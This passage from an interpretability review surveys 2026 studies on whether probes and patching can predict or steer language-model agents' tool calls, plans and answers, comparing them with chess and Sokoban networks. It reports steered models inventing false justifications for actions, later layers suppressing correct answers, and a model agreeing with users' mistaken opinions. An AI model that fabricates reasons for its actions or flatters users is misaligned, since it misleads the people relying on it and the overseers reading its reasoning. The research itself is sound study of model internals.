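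Probes recover even less about future tokens in ordinary text than in poetry. Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a baseline that used only how common each word is. That is about the same distance as from the line break to the rhyme word in the couplets.

### Tool calls and commands

Decisions about tools are more relevant than rhymes for predicting what an agent will do. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether they would call a tool. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes reached an AUC above 95% in three of four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 90% in the fourth. These early predictions agreed with those of probes at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

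Steering along the difference between "tool" and "no tool" activations changed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases at the highest strength, while a vector from an unrelated task changed none. The steered models often generated a false justification for the new decision. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music, but with steering it generated a justification for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

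Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models can decide before they reason. The steering results show that the direction affects the decision, but not that the model had already decided before it began reasoning, because the vector stayed in place while the model wrote its reasoning. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also found that probes could predict tool calls in nearly every model tested, though over much of each network the correlation with the model's choice may have been as low as 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

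The early probes may also be detecting the model's situation rather than a decision it has made. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene. Before any reasoning, a probe identified which of five kinds of situation the model was in, with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, compared with 0.2 for guessing. *Why2Speak* concludes that the model recognises the situation immediately, then uses its reasoning to decide whether to intervene. Situation and decision are hard to separate in a tool benchmark, because a model that recognises that no listed tool fits the request will usually not call one.

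*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reaches a similar interpretation. A probe could decode a model's final answer before the model wrote out its reasoning, and steering could change that answer. But the paper suggests that the probe finds concepts that are enough to determine the answer, rather than a dedicated "answer" feature. This distinction matters if the agent faces a new kind of situation, where the same concepts could lead to a different action, though it may not matter much to an observer who only wants a prediction.

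*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) isolated the action itself more clearly. It studied agents that manage files, using pairs of histories that differ in one token, which makes a particular "move file" command more or less likely. At the last token of the prompt, a single direction estimated for the action recovered most of the effect of patching the full activation. Directions estimated for reading out the state of the files recovered at most 2%. This is good causal evidence about the command the agent is about to write, but not about later commands.

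The grid-world study of GPT-OSS-20B, in which longer sequences of actions were hard to decode, is the closest match to the game experiments. The researchers also tried to change the agent's action by patching in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. Patching a single layer at the tokens just after the prompt, where their probes had found information about the grid, had no effect. Patching changed the action only when it was done in all layers at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the action. Patching the grid tokens this way is almost the same as changing the input, and patching the token before the action is almost the same as changing the decision, so neither result shows that the model forms a plan between the two.

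### Correct answers that later layers lose

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that Leela solves some chess puzzles in an intermediate layer and then plays a different move. Language models can lose a correct answer in a similar way. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models that miscount the letters in a word. Probes could read the correct count from the activations, but the later layers increasingly suppressed it, with most of the effect coming from the last two. The size of the effect varied a lot across the roughly 100 examples.

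*In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave models a classification task with misleading labels on the examples in the prompt. It used the logit lens, which passes an intermediate layer's activations through the output head to get a prediction from that layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the predictions from layers 9 to 11 of 16 were right in nearly every case, but accuracy was 0% by layer 14. Accuracy also fell without the misleading labels, to 49%, so the labels explain only part of the loss. Patching five layers recovered 89.2% of the gap between the two conditions, which supports the result without relying on the logit lens.

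This pattern doesn't always appear. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looked for it in models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and found no sign that Llama-3.1-70B settled on the right answer and then dropped it. The difference between the model's honest and agreeable answers grew steadily up to the last layer.

These cases are also simpler than the chess puzzles. The language models drop a single answer, such as a number or a label, whereas Leela's intermediate layers can favour a move that depends on later moves. No language-model study covered here follows a planned sequence of actions through the layers and finds that the model abandons it. In both settings, though, an observer who reads a middle layer could confidently predict something the model won't do.

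### Existence proof or special case?

One view is that the game studies show that ordinary training can produce look-ahead and that standard tools can find it, so the same tools should work on language models once researchers know where to look. The best example is Gemma-3-27B, where Ma and Rui used only probes and patching to find a specific place, layer and a few attention heads, much as Jenner and colleagues did in Leela. They also checked whether the information a probe finds has any effect, already standard practice in the game studies, and so avoided a mistake about the other models.

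The other view is that the games are special cases, mainly because of their spatial layout. The failed probe for "the action in *n* steps" is strong evidence for this, because probes can read the same network's plan square by square. The GPT-OSS-20B result also supports this view, since patching found no plan even though the task was about as close to a maze as a language task can be.

Spatial layout can't be essential, though. The small transformer that finds paths in trees reads its input as a shuffled list, and researchers can still read up to five steps of its route. Claude's planned rhyme has no position on a board either. In both cases, as in the games, researchers could identify a place to look for the plan, such as the line break. That requirement is weaker than a spatial layout, but an agent halfway through a long programming task may not meet it.

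The mechanisms also seem to differ from task to task. The attention heads that carry information about rhymes in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal. Researchers may therefore have to search for the mechanism again for each kind of action, whereas in Sokoban the same channels represent every route.

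Training may matter as much as layout. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training gives models little reason to plan, because they always continue from the correct text, even after a bad prediction. Models trained with reinforcement learning must continue from the results of their own earlier choices, as the Sokoban network does after it pushes a box into a corner. If this is right, researchers should find more planning in agents trained on long tasks than in the models from the rhyme studies.

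Researchers could test the two explanations by training a language model with rewards on Sokoban levels written as text, until it plays as well as the DRC. If layout matters more, the model's route should still be much harder to read than the DRC's. If training matters more, probes on the tokens after the board should find the route, and changing it there should change the model's moves.
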